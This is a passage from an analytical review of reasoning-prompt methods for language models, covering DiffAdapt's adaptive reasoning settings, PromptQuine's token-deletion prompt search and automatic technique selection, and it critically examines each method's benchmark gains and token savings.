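A good choice of method can also save computation. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *DiffAdapt*, tested three settings for Qwen3-4B, which differ in how the reasoning opens, how many tokens it may use, and the temperature. In the Easy setting, the reasoning opens with a remark that the problem looks straightforward and may use 40% of the maximum number of tokens. In Normal, it opens with a promise of clear, logical steps and may use the maximum. In Hard, it opens with a plan to outline the main method and may use only half the maximum, on the grounds that the model will probably fail anyway.

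An oracle then picked the shortest correct solution of the three, or simply the shortest solution if all three were wrong.

| Benchmark (Qwen3-4B) | Best fixed setting (%) | Oracle (%) | Tokens, Normal | Tokens, oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 93.5 | 96.2 | 562 | 198 |
| MATH-500 | 96.2 | 98.0 | 2,662 | 1,279 |
| GPQA | 50.5 | 70.2 | 3,022 | 1,001 |
| MMLU-Pro | 65.4 | 74.6 | 2,076 | 690 |
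| Minerva | 55.2 | 65.8 | 2,795 | 866 |
| OlympiadBench | 73.6 | 76.9 | 6,722 | 2,756 |
| AIME 2024 | 60.0 | 66.7 | 10,672 | 4,429 |
| AIME 2025 | 53.3 | 56.7 | 13,733 | 4,675 |

The oracle's average gain over the best fixed setting was 7.2 points. The paper's introduction gives this gain as over 10%, which is correct only as a relative increase.

These scores have the same weakness as the oracle for the logic puzzles, because three attempts are more likely to include a right answer than one. The largest gain was on GPQA, where each question has four options and three blind guesses would include the right one 58% of the time. On the two AIME tests, where a guess is almost never right, the gains were two problems and one problem out of 30, respectively. Guessing doesn't explain all the gains, because the oracle also gained over 10 points on Minerva, a set of science problems.

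The savings in length are larger and more consistent, at about 63% of the tokens compared with Normal. But the oracle could stop early on problems it was going to get wrong, which a real system can't do without knowing the answer. It also benefited from any correct solution that happened to be short.

DiffAdapt replaces the oracle with a small neural network that predicts which setting to use from the model's hidden state after the question. With Qwen3-4B, it saved 22.4% of the tokens, about a third of the oracle's savings, and its accuracy was similar to or better than that of the fixed settings. It saved about 10% with two other models. The hidden state therefore contains some useful information about how much reasoning a problem needs. However, the three settings differ mainly in reasoning length, and none specifies what a step should record.

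### Searching for a better prompt

A program can search for a new prompt instead of choosing among a few. That prompt's accuracy gives a rough estimate of how good the best fixed prompt might be.

Wang, Hu and Bing (2025), in *Evolving Prompts In-Context*, searched for better prompts by deleting tokens. Their simplest method tries removing each token in turn, from left to right, and keeps each deletion that doesn't noticeably lower accuracy on validation problems. It repeats this until no further deletion helps. The full method, PromptQuine, maintains a population of shortened prompts, makes random deletions in copies of them, and retains the most accurate versions.

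A phrase from earlier work, which proposed working the problem out step by step "to be sure we have the right answer," had raised InstructGPT's accuracy on MultiArith to 81.5%, compared with 78.7% for "Let's think step by step." The deletion method shortened that phrase to "Let's work out step by step sure we right answer", which scored 86.7%. This is 8 points higher than "Let's think step by step," or 48 of the 600 problems. The gain is too large to be only noise, though choosing the winner from many versions may have inflated it.

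A person would be unlikely to write that phrase, and nothing in its wording explains why it works better. It also doesn't specify what the model should record at each step. The gain is therefore better evidence of how sensitive InstructGPT, a model from 2022, was to wording than of which template suits arithmetic.

Wang, Hu and Bing also found that the search can easily get stuck. When they deleted tokens in a random order, different runs ended with prompts that varied a lot in accuracy. PromptQuine found good prompts more reliably than random search did, but no method is guaranteed to find the best possible prompt.

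A less compute-intensive approach is to let a language model match prompting techniques to a task. In *Automatic Prompt Generation via Adaptive Selection of Prompting Techniques*, Ikenoue, Tashiro and Kuroyanagi (2025) grouped tasks with similar descriptions, then had Gemini 2.5 Pro select three or four techniques for each group from a list of about 15. Every prompt included a role for the model, a reasoning technique, and either an emotional appeal or mild stress. For a new task, the system found the group closest to the task's description and wrote a prompt using that group's techniques, without needing to test any prompts on sample problems.

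On the 23 tasks of BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a more difficult successor to BIG-Bench Hard, Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged 23.9% with the benchmark's own prompts, which include "Think step by step", and 28.0% with the new ones. Nearly two-thirds of the gain came from one task, counting objects, where accuracy rose from 10.8% to 70.0%. Without that task, the averages would be 24.5% and about 26%.

The new prompts did worse than the originals on 10 of the 23 tasks. On a task about geometric shapes, accuracy fell from 33.6% to 17.6%. The scoring left out any response without a properly formatted answer, including those that reached the token limit before giving one. The measured accuracy would therefore be too high for a prompt that leads to long, unfinished solutions.

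We would expect these large gains on a few tasks and losses on many others if the right method matters only for certain problems. The object-counting result resembles the benefit of keeping a running count for parity. To find out whether the hand-written templates for such tasks are the best available, a search would have to vary what each step records and then test the best template it finds on new problems. Deleting words from a trigger phrase can't vary what each step records.
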